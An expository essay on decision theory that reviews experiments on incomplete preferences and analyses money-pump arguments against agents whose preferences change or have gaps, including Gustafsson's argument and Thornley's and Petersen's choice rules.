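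*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) studies choices that don't depend on taste. Its 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, so they all wanted to win the money and could be unsure only about the shapes. In each round, they stated what chance of winning the prize would be as good as a bet on the left shape, did the same for the right shape, and then chose between the two bets. They could answer the first two questions with a range instead of a single number, and could leave the final choice partly or wholly to chance.

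Someone with complete preferences may like to hedge, so wanting to randomise doesn't prove that a person's preferences are incomplete. In an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, half of the participants chose more than once to let chance decide between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds. In a follow-up, about half of these repeat randomisers would never pay even a small amount to randomise, which suggests that they didn't know what to choose. About a third would always pay.

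Halevy and colleagues avoid this problem by working out which combinations of answers are possible for someone who has complete preferences and likes to hedge. People gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, or about a sixth of all rounds, their answers were not among these combinations. In just over half of all rounds, the answers fitted ordinary expected utility theory.

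Two of the comparisons, one between squares and one between rectangles, used shapes of almost identical relative size. People picked the larger shape about equally often (58% for the squares and 55% for the rectangles), so the tasks were similarly difficult. For the squares, half of the participants put each bet at exactly 50% and 32% gave a range, compared with 18% and 54% for the rectangles. Squares differ only in side length, whereas one rectangle can be taller and the other wider. The difference in responses fits the idea that gaps arise when people have to weigh several things against one another, and it is hard to explain if gaps and indifference are the same thing.

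*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, found failures of both completeness and transitivity in the same data. Most models of incomplete preferences, including the unanimity representation, assume transitivity, so they could explain only part of that behaviour.

### Becoming consistent without feedback

If people learn their own preferences as they go, some of the inconsistency in short experiments may be temporary. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times. The participants received no feedback or new information. They could defer a choice, which cost them 50 pence or cents if that menu was later drawn for payment.

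In the first round, 34% of people made choices that a strict and complete ranking could explain perfectly. By the fifth round, 57.5% did. The share whose binary choices violated transitivity fell from 25% to 12%, and the average time per decision fell from about 21 seconds to 8. But the share of people who deferred at least once in a round hardly changed, from 16% to 15%.

These results suggest that much of the early inconsistency came from people who hadn't yet worked out what they wanted or how to compare lotteries. Those who became consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't, as we would expect if they were solving a problem. An agent that settles gaps arbitrarily and then follows its own precedents would also become more consistent, but it is less clear why that should depend on ability. The steady rate of deferral suggests that a smaller group had difficulty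 that didn't go away with practice. Seven per cent of people deferred all five times at one or more of the menus.

About a quarter of participants were consistent across all 75 decisions, if we allow for indifference. More than half of these needed that allowance because they had picked different lotteries from the same menu on different occasions. Dohmen and Gerasimou treat every lottery a person ever picked from a menu as one of that person's best options. This is reasonable, but a person who can't rank two lotteries and picks at random would produce the same record.

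Some people in the gift-card experiment may also have learned what they preferred as they made decisions. Gerasimou analysed the first and second halves of each person's decisions separately. Of the 74 people who could defer and whose choices were well explained by a model, 17 moved from a model with incomplete preferences to one with complete preferences, while 8 moved the other way. Only 15 had the same best model in both halves and overall. So an ordering that we recover from one session may better describe a stage in someone's thinking than a lasting feature of the person.

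### Noise and the cost of thinking

A person with complete preferences who makes random errors can behave very much like a person with incomplete ones. If they value one headset at £20.50 and another at £20, and their judgement of each is often off by a pound or two, they will frequently reverse their choice, and a small improvement to one headset may not change it. Letting such people defer could also make their choices more consistent, since they would tend to skip the closest decisions. Costa-Gomes and colleagues' correction doesn't deal with this, because it accounts for which menus people skipped but simulates choices from the others as if all were equally hard.

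Noise explains other findings less well. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants tended to report gaps in their preferences when gambles were relatively far apart, not when they were nearly identical. It is also unclear why errors alone would make people give ranges for rectangles and exact figures for squares.

Someone with complete preferences might still pay to defer a choice, because thinking takes effort and the expected fees were small. In the later headset experiment, a deferral cost 50p only if the computer drew that menu out of 26 and the person was among the one in four who won, so the expected cost was about half a penny. For that, the person could avoid comparing five lists of product features for a decision that would probably never count. In the gift-card and lottery experiments, the expected cost was a little over half a penny per deferral.

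Response times are evidence against simple laziness. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants were slowest when they reported a gap in their preferences, and people choosing gift cards took longer to defer when the menu was longer. They seem to have tried to decide before giving up. But a person who gives up after ten seconds might have found a preference after a minute. Deferral could also reflect changing tastes or a wish to keep options open. Halevy and colleagues avoid that problem by asking everything at once, but their experiment tests only uncertainty about facts.

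None of these direct tests varies people's endowments, so they suggest that some people have gaps in their preferences but don't show that those gaps are why people keep their mugs. An experimenter could find out by running the test suggested earlier, which compares the range of sums each person is undecided about with the difference between their buying and selling prices. The closest existing studies measure how imprecise people's valuations are. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer reviewed those studies in 2015 and found mixed results on whether imprecision contributes much to the price difference.

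## Exploiting an agent whose preferences change

Whether a trader can exploit an agent depends more on which way the agent's preferences change than on whether they change. A trader can't charge people for swapping their mugs if they refuse to swap, but some other agents would pay to swap again and again.

Suppose a trader charges $1 to swap A for B or B for A, and three agents would each pay up to $2 for whichever one they prefer at the time.

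- An agent that grows attached to what it holds prefers A when it has A and B when it has B. It refuses every swap, so the trader earns nothing.
- An agent that always wants what it lacks prefers B when it has A and A when it has B. It pays for every swap, and after ten swaps it has A again and is $10 poorer.
- An agent whose tastes drift prefers A on Monday and B on Tuesday, whatever it holds. If it starts with B, it pays $1 for A on Monday and $1 for B on Tuesday. It ends up where it began, but $2 poorer.

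All three agents have complete and transitive preferences at every moment. The accepted-trade relation contains a cycle for the agent that wants what it lacks, but not for the attached agent. The drifting agent has a different relation each day, and we see the trader's profit only when we combine the relations from the two days.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives an example of drift. A friend has spare tickets for two musicals this evening, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton* and pay a little for that ticket rather than take the other for free. In the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights* and pay a little to switch. You have paid twice for a ticket that you could have had for nothing. Pettigrew says that anyone whose preference between two options switches can be exploited like this, whatever the reason for the switch. This is true if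 the switch happens regardless of what you bought in the morning. But if buying the *Hamilton* ticket had made you attached to it, you would have turned down the afternoon offer.

Paying twice isn't always a loss, either. Someone who rents a bicycle on Monday and a kayak on Tuesday gets what they want on both days. The drifting agent loses money because it cares only about what it has at the end.

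### Planning for a change

An agent that expects its preferences to change can plan in several ways. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, without considering whether it will follow through, and picks again when its preferences change. (*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes this from myopic choice, where the agent treats each offer as the only choice it will ever make.) A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best plan that it will follow. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it, even if it later prefers something else.

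Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described the first two approaches, calling naive people "spendthrifts" and sophisticated choice "consistent planning". The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. For the drifting agent, the three approaches lead to different results:

| Approach | Monday | Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays $1 for A | Pays $1 for B | B, $2 poorer |
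| Sophisticated | Keeps B | Keeps B | B, no cost |
| Resolute | Pays $1 for A | Keeps A | A, $1 poorer |

The naive agent does worse than the sophisticated one by the preferences of both days. The resolute agent, who ends up with A and $1 less, does better than the sophisticated one, who has B, by Monday's preferences but worse by Tuesday's.

Foresight also protects the agent that always wants what it lacks, if it knows how many offers are coming. Suppose it holds A and expects exactly ten offers. It will accept the last one whatever it holds by then. Accepting the ninth as well would leave it with A again and $2 poorer, while refusing the ninth would leave it with B for $1, which it prefers. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, so a sophisticated agent refuses nine times and pays once. If there is no last offer, the agent can't reason backward in this way. A resolute agent is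 protected even without a last offer, because it buys B immediately and refuses to swap after that.

The attached agent needs foresight before it becomes attached. Suppose the pizza agent ranks mushroom above pepperoni while it still holds cheese, and expects a trader to offer pepperoni first and then mushroom. A naive agent takes the pepperoni, planning to swap it for mushroom, but grows attached to it and keeps it. A sophisticated agent turns down the pepperoni and waits for the mushroom. A resolute agent takes the pepperoni and then swaps it for mushroom as planned.

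In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond gave a similar example with higher stakes. Someone would most like to try a drug and then stop, but would rather abstain than become addicted. They know that after trying the drug they will want to continue. A naive person tries it and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated person abstains. A resolute person, if anyone can be that resolute, tries it and stops.

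It isn't obvious that sticking to such a plan is rational. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, distinguishes two ways to understand resoluteness. On one reading, a plan made on Monday limits what the agent may rationally do on Tuesday, whatever the agent then prefers. Critics object that past decisions shouldn't affect what is rational now unless they affect what the agent now wants. On the other reading, making the plan affects what the agent prefers on Tuesday. But then the drifting agent never comes to prefer B, so being resolute prevents the drift in its preferences.

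*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which people with changing tastes choose the same consumption plan whether they are naive or sophisticated about the changes, and never revise it. A single unchanging utility function can then represent the plan, and the person is less vulnerable to exploitation.

### Paying to prevent a change

On Monday, the drifting agent thinks A is worth $2 more than B, so it would pay up to $2 in total to swap B for A and make sure that it still has A after Tuesday. If the swap costs $1, it would pay up to $1 more for the guarantee. Strotz calls this precommitment and thinks it is common. People put money into savings plans with poor returns so that they can't spend it, and Strotz chose to receive an academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he earned less interest that way. He expects people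 to regret such arrangements later, because they would have no reason to make them if there were no risk of changing their minds.

Strotz was mainly interested in impatience. The person described earlier prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 but switches when the time comes, so their preferences change in the same way as those of the Monday and Tuesday agent. Strotz shows that, in his model, people voluntarily stick to their consumption plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate. Sellers and recruiters can take advantage of people who don't discount this way. His examples include used cars sold with no down payment and nothing due for two months, and the leave that the US Army gave new volunteers as soon as they enlisted.

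The trader can also sell precommitment. Suppose the trader charges 90 cents on Monday to lock A in a safe, and $1.90 on Tuesday to open the safe and swap A for B. The agent also paid $1 for Monday's swap, so it has paid $3.80 in total and has B again. This works only if the agent doesn't know on Monday that the safe will open. If it knows, the lock is worthless to it, so it keeps B and pays nothing. The scheme therefore fails the requirement that the victim of a money pump know in advance what the trader will offer.

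The agent might instead pay to keep its preferences from changing. On Monday it values this as much as the lock, since either way it will still have A after Tuesday. But with the lock it will want B on Tuesday, whereas if its preferences don't change it will be content with A. Someone who could change the agent's preferences could also charge it for leaving them alone.

The drifting agent would pay to keep its preferences from changing, but not every agent would. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. He considers spending more time with a friend who has the balance right, because he expects his preferences to move towards hers. He might pay for this change.

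### Are later selves like other people?

David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bookie can exploit a couple who disagree in the same way as one person whose beliefs change. Suppose a wife thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and her husband thinks there is a 40% chance. She will pay 59 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and he will sell an identical ticket for 41 cents. The bookie trades with both and makes 18 cents whether or not it rains. Yet nobody would call the couple irrational just for disagreeing, so perhaps a person who prefers A on Monday and B on Tuesday isn't irrational either.

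*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) develops this idea. It considers series of choices that a person makes even though, at every moment, they would prefer a different series. Philosophers often infer that the preferences behind such a series must be irrational, because the person ought to make each choice but ought not to make the whole series. Hedden replies that at any moment a person can choose only which decision to make at that moment. You can decide on Monday to keep A, but on Tuesday you can decide again. If each decision was reasonable given what you then wanted and expected, you haven't been irrational, even if you end up poorer.

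According to Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, Hedden's later book claims that all requirements of rationality apply at a single time, and that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* explains that, on this view, any requirement about how things should be across time must follow from requirements about how they should be at each time.

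An opponent can reply that the couple are two people, while the agent is one, so it can foresee on Monday what it will do on Tuesday and will bear the whole loss. This is a good criticism of the naive agent, which could have kept B for free and so made a mistake by its own Monday preferences. But a couple who share a bank account and know how each other bets would have the same reason to avoid the bookie. The mistake is in the naive agent's planning, since a sophisticated agent with the same changing preferences loses nothing.

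### The Russian nobleman

Foresight doesn't always prevent the loss. Hedden adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a 20-year-old Russian nobleman. He is a fervent leftist but knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now giving $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two donations would cancel out.

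Suppose that, at either age, he values a donation to his own side at 3 and one to the other side at −3, and that each donation costs him 1. He then values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Donations | At 20 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | 2 | −4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |
| Right only | −4 | 2 |

His younger and older selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. At both ages, he would rather make neither donation than both. But at 20 he does better by donating to the left, whatever he will do at 60. If he won't donate to the right, donating to the left gives him 2 rather than 0, and if he will, it gives him −2 rather than −4. At 60 he does better by donating to the right, whatever he did at 20. So he makes both donations, and a printer who makes leaflets for both parties could earn $100,000 from him.

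He foresees the loss and will bear it, but this doesn't show that he made a mistake at 20, because if he hadn't signed the contract, he would have ended up with the outcome he then liked least. Hedden thinks signing would be a mistake if the 20-year-old believed that he would carry out whatever he decided, since he should then decide to donate to the left at 20 and not to the right at 60. But if he doesn't think he can control what he will do at 60, signing is reasonable.

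McClennen would say that the nobleman should resolve to make neither donation, since at either age he prefers this to making both. But this resolution is hard to keep. If he holds back at 20, he still does better by donating at 60, and by then his younger self can't stop him. Two separate people could at least sign a contract with each other. In Parfit's original story, the young man signs a document giving away land he will inherit, and makes his wife promise never to let him cancel it. This prevents waste, but only by giving the younger man everything he wants and the older man nothing.

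Hedden mentions philosophers who think that rational agents must be able to make decisions that bind their later selves. If they are right, the nobleman is irrational because he lacks self-control. His change from leftist at 20 to rightist at 60 need not be irrational.

### Worse off by which standard?

Judging how well an agent has done is harder when its preferences change, as Mandler's welfare objection suggested. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. If a person's preferences determine what is better for them, whichever option this person chooses will be the worse one for them.

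The naive agent loses by the standards of both Monday and Tuesday, because on both days it prefers B to B with $2 less. Pettigrew accepts that such losses are real but denies that they make changing preferences irrational. You may never meet a friend who offers those tickets at those prices. A constant preference for *In the Heights* would have saved you money here, but if you could choose only once, in the morning, it would have led you to the show you actually liked less at that time. No constant preference does better than changing preferences in every situation by the standards of both the morning and the afternoon.

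Pettigrew contrasts this with incoherent beliefs, such as being 90% confident that someone is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that they are under six feet. Such beliefs can also lead people to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But in that case we can measure the payoffs with one fixed utility function, and some coherent set of beliefs would do better on average across all the bets one might face, whatever the person's actual height. If preferences change, there is no fixed utility function for this comparison.

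Pettigrew proposes that people make decisions using a weighted average of their past, present and future utilities. This assumes that we can measure the values of different selves on a common scale. Suppose the drifting agent thinks A is worth $2 more than B on Monday and $2 less on Tuesday. If it always gives both days equal weight, A and B are worth the same to it, so it won't pay to swap one for the other. If it gives 75% of the weight to the current day and 25% to the other, it will pay up to $1 for a swap on either day (75% of $2 minus 25% of $2). A trader can then still charge it 90 cents to swap B for A on Monday and another 90 cents to swap back on Tuesday.

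The nobleman can give more weight to his present values and still keep his money. If he gives weight w to his present values and 1 − w to his values at the other age, a donation to his present side is worth 2w − 4(1 − w), or 6w − 4. This is positive only if w is more than two-thirds. So if he gives his present values 60% of the weight at both ages, he makes neither donation.

Pettigrew nevertheless denies that we must give all our past, present and future selves equal weight. We often share few memories, beliefs or values with our distant past and future selves, so decisions that counted them all equally could feel as if they weren't our own. Pettigrew allows people to give more weight to their present values, and accepts that this will sometimes leave them exploitable.

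### When the trader causes the change

Equal weights have another drawback if a person can influence their own future values. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and working in conservation. She knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more, and so make police work suit her better. If all her selves count equally, an option can rank higher just because choosing it would give her values that fit it.

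Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that outside forces can change our values too. A trader can do this by choosing what someone starts with. The loss-averse person described earlier, who values a mug at $5 but counts losses double, would pay at most $2.50 for one. Suppose a shop lends them a mug for a week and then asks them to return it or pay $4. If they have come to regard the mug as theirs, returning it is a loss of 10 and paying is a loss of 8, so they pay the $4.

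This person is attached to what they have, so nobody could charge them for swapping back and forth. The accepted-trade relation doesn't show the danger because it records only choices in which the agent could keep what it had, but at the end of the week the person can't keep both the mug and the $4.

A naive person accepts the loan, planning to return the mug. A sophisticated person who expects to pay $4 at the end of the week turns the loan down, and a resolute person borrows the mug and gives it back. Whether the shop has harmed the naive customer depends on which preferences are used to judge, because buying the mug for $4 was worse than going without it by their original preferences but better by their new ones. If the customer gives equal weight to both, they will pay up to $3.75 to keep the mug, which is $1.25 more than they would have paid before the loan.

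## Exploiting an agent whose preferences have gaps

An agent whose preferences have gaps can end up with less than it could have had, even if those preferences never change. Suppose the pizza agent prefers a pepperoni pizza with extra slices (A+) to an ordinary one (A), and prefers A to having the same pizza and a dollar less (A−). It can't rank a mushroom pizza (B) against any of the three. It starts with A and knows in advance what a trader will offer.

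Philosophers test such an agent with two short series of offers. In single-souring, the trader first offers to swap the agent's pepperoni pizza (A) for a mushroom one (B). If the agent refuses, the trading ends and it keeps A. If it accepts, the trader offers to swap the pizzas back for a dollar, which would leave the agent with A−. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, because B is unranked against both A and A−. But an agent that makes both swaps ends up with its original pizza and one dollar less.

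In single-sweetening, the first offer is the same, but the second is A+ in exchange for B. An agent that accepts both offers gets extra slices for free. One that refuses the first offer keeps A, which is worse than the A+ it could have had, even though it can't rank A against B.

The trader gains only from single-souring. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats only this kind of loss as a sign of irrationality, because people with sensible preferences can't always avoid missing a gain. Suppose a trader keeps offering you another dollar, without end. You can stop at any point and keep the money, but if you never stop, you have to give it all back and pay a fee. Whenever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. If missing a sure gain were irrational, preferring more money to less would be irrational too.

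This excuse doesn't apply to single-sweetening, which ends after two offers. An agent with complete preferences that knew about both offers in advance would never end up with A. So when an agent with incomplete preferences misses A+, it seems fair to criticize how it chooses, even if nobody has exploited it.

### Forced losses and permitted losses

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A faces a forcing pump. Single-souring is non-forcing, because the agent's preferences allow it to go along or refuse at every step. Gustafsson thinks this makes it a poor way to earn money. The agent may accept B and keep it, in which case the trader has only exchanged one pizza for another.

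If the trader doesn't care which pizza it is left with, the scheme works better than this suggests. An agent that decides every unranked swap by coin toss pays the dollar one time in four, so the trader makes 25 cents per series on average and never loses anything. An agent with the same preferences but a better rule for choosing pays nothing.

### Gustafsson's case against gaps

To show that gaps are irrational, Gustafsson builds a forcing money pump. He first uses single-souring to argue that an agent with gaps must choose cautiously. Starting with an agent that makes both swaps, he reasons as follows:

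1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so making both swaps is irrational.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences aren't, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap can't be the irrational one. By then A is gone, only the options that remain should matter, and the agent can't rank B and A−. The mistake must be the first swap, when the agent gave up something better than what it ended up with.
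4. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if the agent would have gone on to keep B.

An agent with gaps must therefore take precautions. It must not risk ending up with something worse than it could have now, unless taking the risk might also lead to something better. This protects it against single-souring, because it keeps A. But Gustafsson then describes a series of offers in which the precautions themselves cost money. The agent again starts with A, and the trading ends as soon as it accepts one of these offers:

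1. Keep A for a fee of $1.
2. Keep A for a fee of $2.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay a fee of $1.

The agent could refuse all four offers and keep A for nothing. To see what a cautious agent does, we work backward from the fourth offer, which it may accept or refuse because it can't rank A against B with a $1 fee. If it refuses the third offer, it risks paying $1 for B, which it could have had for free, and the other possible result, A, isn't better than B. So it accepts the third offer. At the second offer, it therefore chooses between A with a $2 fee and B, and it may do either because it can't rank them. If it refuses the first offer, it risks paying $2 for A instead of $1, and the other possible result, B, isn't better than A with a $1 fee. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1. This money pump is forcing, unlike single-souring.

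Gustafsson also assumes that rational preferences don't force anyone to act irrationally in any possible situation. So if gaps in your preferences would make you pay such a trader, the gaps are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the trader is.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the agent needs to take precautions against itself. An agent that knows it accepts only offers it definitely prefers to what it has also knows that it will refuse the last three offers, so it has no reason to pay the $1 fee for protection against them. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will choose between unranked options, and replies that his argument makes no assumptions about what the agent believes, so certainty makes no difference. This looks more like a fault in the argument than a defence of it, because whether the agent has a reason to pay for protection depends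 on what it believes it will do.

He does accept that a related objection would block the argument. If an agent is certain to follow a rule, perhaps it would be irrational to break the rule when the time comes. That would contradict step 3, according to which only the remaining options matter.

### Keeping what one has

Under status quo maintenance, the agent accepts only definite improvements. This blocks single-souring, because the agent refuses to give up A for B. No trader can charge this agent for a round trip of any length, and if its preferences are transitive, it can't end up with anything worse than it started with. It doesn't need to remember anything or know what is coming. It also refuses all four offers above.

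Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* defends the policy as a reasonable heuristic for people who regard some options as incommensurate in value. It responds to Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who argue that "better than" isn't transitive. If people can have gaps in their preferences and keep what they have, we may not need such a radical conclusion.

The policy fails in single-sweetening, where the agent refuses B and so never gets the chance to take A+. Foresight doesn't help if the agent applies the policy to each swap separately. The agent can predict that it would refuse to swap B for A+, so it sees no reason to take B.

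The agent does better if it applies the policy to whole plans, as in the version of Bewley's theory where the status quo is whatever the agent was planning to do. Its original plan is to keep A. Taking B and then swapping it for A+ is a definite improvement on that plan, so the agent adopts the new plan. Once it holds B, its status quo is the plan to get A+, so it makes the second swap. This works only if the agent knows about the second offer when it considers the first.

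Status quo maintenance also gives no guidance to an agent that has nothing to keep. Suppose the agent has no pizza and must choose between two menus. One offers A for $1 or B for free, and the other offers A for free or B for $1. Whichever menu it picks, it may then pay for a pizza that the other menu offered for free. Gustafsson uses a sequence of this form to show that precautions can't always prevent this, since both menus carry the same risk.

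### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule that covers this case, under which an agent never chooses an option that is definitely worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent picks the first menu, it has turned down a free pepperoni pizza, so it can't pay for one and takes the free mushroom pizza. If it picks the second menu, it takes the free pepperoni pizza. In single-souring, it may swap A for B, but it won't then accept A− because it has already given up A.

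The rule also makes it safe for the agent to turn down the first offer in the series of four. An agent that has refused a free B won't pay for one later, and an agent that has refused to pay $1 for A won't pay $2.

A rule like this would be less attractive if it sometimes required the agent to act against its preferences. Thornley shows that it doesn't, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what the offers will be, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has given up A, and the rule now forbids A−. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers A− to everything else it can still get. But then everything else is also worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept A.

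Without that foresight, the rule can be impossible to follow. Suppose the agent gives up A because the trader promised B in return, but the trader then withdraws the promise and offers only to sell A back for $1 or $2. The rule forbids paying either price. The agent presumably ought to pay $1, so the rule needs an exception for surprises.

As stated, the rule covers only options the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't solve single-sweetening. An agent that keeps A follows the rule, because it has turned down B and A isn't worse than B. Thornley adds a forward-looking rule that the agent should not settle for an option while a definitely better one is still available.

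### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns these ideas into a formal rule for choosing among plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable given what it can still do. It then drops any that were definitely worse than another plan at an earlier point. It may follow any plan that remains.

In single-souring, the agent has three plans at the start: keep A, take B and keep it, or take B and then trade B for A−. The third is worse than the first, so the agent follows one of the other two. If it takes B and the trader then offers A−, either pizza would be acceptable based on the remaining options alone, but the agent keeps B because it has already ruled out ending up with A−. In single-sweetening, the agent rules out keeping A because it could get A+, so it accepts B. The rule guarantees that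 it won't end up with A, but it may still keep B instead of swapping it for A+ and getting the extra slices.

The word "strong" comes from a rule for single choices that Richard Bradley (2015) proposes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first removes every option that is definitely worse than another. It then removes any option that it considers exactly as good as one it has removed, and repeats this second step until no more options can be removed. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the second step removes nothing more.

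If the agent's preferences contain a cycle with a strict preference, the process can remove every option. The person in the example is indifferent between law and the clarinet, and between the clarinet and better-paid law, but prefers better-paid law to law. They first remove law, which leads them to remove the clarinet and then better-paid law. Bradley proves that the agent always has an option left exactly when its preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means they contain no such cycle.

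Petersen assumes this condition instead of transitivity, and considers decision problems with finitely many steps. He calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can force it into a loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when it could have avoided doing so. His main results are:

- An agent that treats every choice as its last can't be forced into a loss when it faces no uncertainty. It doesn't even need Dynamic Strong Maximality for this, only Bradley's rule.
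- A naive agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality is also opportunistic when it faces no uncertainty. Any plan it accepts now will remain acceptable to it later, and its earlier self would agree with any plan it accepts later.
- This is still true under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- For a sophisticated agent, Bradley's rule isn't enough to ensure opportunism, but Dynamic Strong Maximality is. This holds under uncertainty even if the probabilities depend on the agent's plans, as they might if somebody predicts its later choices and acts on the prediction.

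A resolute agent is safe without any special proof, because it picks a plan that isn't worse than another and sticks to it.

The sophisticated agent has to predict its own later choices, but its preferences don't determine what it will choose at a gap. Gustafsson's agent guards against the worst choice it might make. Petersen's agent uses a method from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. It solves the whole problem once for each choice it might make at the gap and picks its favourite solution. In the series of four offers, one solution is to refuse everything and keep A. That is better than paying $1 for A, so Petersen's agent doesn't pay.

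This assumes the agent can settle now how it will later choose across a gap. That is too optimistic for the Russian nobleman, who at 60 will have a strong reason to abandon any plan he makes at 20. But the pizza agent will have no such reason, because its preferences won't have changed and won't favour leaving the plan.

Agents rarely know exactly what they will be offered. Suppose the agent holds A and is considering B, but isn't sure that anyone will offer it A+ later. Of the two utility functions used earlier, the first values pepperoni at 3 and mushroom at 2, the second reverses these numbers, and both add 0.1 for extra slices. If the chance of being offered A+ is 50%, the plan to take B and swap it for A+ if possible has an expected value of 2.55 on both functions. Keeping A is worth 3 on the first and 2 on the second, so the agent can't rank the two plans and may keep A. If the chance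 is above about 91%, the plan to swap is better on both functions, and keeping A is no longer acceptable.

No rule protects the agent from offers that it hasn't thought of. If it believes that the trader will offer only B, it may keep A and later learn that it could have got A+ in two swaps. Petersen blames this on the agent's ignorance rather than the gaps in its preferences, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake.

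### Two goods at once

An agent that follows status quo maintenance can miss improvements even if no trader sets out to test it. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) identifies a trap for agents that hold more than one good. Suppose the agent has a pepperoni pizza (A) and a mushroom pizza (B). Someone offers it a better mushroom pizza (B+) for A. It can't rank B+ against A, so it refuses. Someone else offers it a better pepperoni pizza (A+) for B, and it refuses for the same reason. If it had accepted both offers, it would have had A+ and B+, a better version of each pizza.

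An agent that treats its choices as precedents can't refuse both offers. Once it has refused to trade A for B+, it treats A as better than B+. Since A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B, it must also treat A+ as better than B, so it accepts the second offer and trades B for A+. It ends up with A and A+, which isn't definitely worse than A+ and B+.

The supplement to *Choices without preferences* simulates how often such traps matter when offers arrive at random. Each good has two attributes, valued between 0 and 1, and an agent prefers one good to another only if the first is at least as high on both attributes and higher on at least one. An agent holds two goods and can swap one for a new good in each of 50 trading periods. If agents A and B get the same offers, A has done better than B if their goods can be paired so that each of A's goods is at least as good as its match and at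 least one is better.

The comparison ran a million times for each pair of policies. In these runs, the agent with precedents chose at random whenever its preferences and precedents didn't settle the choice.

| Policies compared | First did better | Second did better |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo maintenance and random choice | Often | 0.24% of the time |
| Precedents and random choice | Often | Never |
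| Precedents and status quo maintenance | 0.34% of the time | Never |

Mandler's trap can occur, but it is rare, at least with two goods and random offers. An agent that keeps what it has (status quo maintenance) does almost as well as one that remembers all its past choices. In the few runs where random choice beats status quo maintenance, the random agent presumably happened to choose as an agent with precedents would have.

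These results depend on a perfect memory. In other runs, each precedent had a 1% chance of disappearing in every period, so about 60% of those from the first period would survive to the last. Status quo maintenance then sometimes beat precedents. When the chance of forgetting was 10%, fewer than 1% of the earliest precedents would survive, and status quo maintenance had a much larger advantage. The agent with precedents also lost much of its advantage over random choice.

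Single-souring shows why. An agent that remembers choosing B over A won't later give up B for A−. If it forgets, it may choose at random and take A−. An agent that declines unranked offers unless a precedent requires it to accept is less vulnerable, because it keeps what it has when it forgets a precedent. Further simulations confirm that this agent copes better with forgetting than one that chooses at random, and that an agent that accepts unranked offers by default copes worse.

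The simulations don't include Thornley's rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality, but both rules also depend on memory. An agent that no longer remembers giving up A has no reason to refuse A−.

### Is memory a preference in disguise?

Suppose two agents both hold B, and a trader offers each of them A−. One has had B from the start, while the other gave up A for it. The first may accept, but under Thornley's rule the second must refuse. One could say that the second agent cares about how it came to hold B, and prefers B to "A−, when I could have kept A for free". If so, the rule protects the agent by adding a preference about histories, rather than by making gaps safe.

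Wentworth raised a similar issue in a discussion with Petersen, pointing out that the preferences such an agent reveals by its choices may differ from the ones the rule started with. Petersen replied that choices reveal less than this suggests. An agent that can have A, A+ or B may pick B, then pick A+ when it faces the same menu again, so its first choice wasn't a sign that it preferred B.

The objection is partly right, because we can always redescribe the agent's behavior as a preference over histories. If the mushroom pizza came with a $5 fee and was still unranked against A, the second agent would choose it over A−. An observer might conclude that the agent was paying to avoid feeling cheated. But the agent doesn't judge the mushroom pizza with the fee to be worse than A−, so it gives up nothing by its own preferences.

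A person who resented having been cheated might refuse to deal with the same trader again, even if offered A+ for A. Thornley's agent would accept the offer, because the rule never requires it to turn down a definite improvement if it knew what was coming. We would expect a real preference about the past to sometimes outweigh another preference, but the agent's apparent preference never does.

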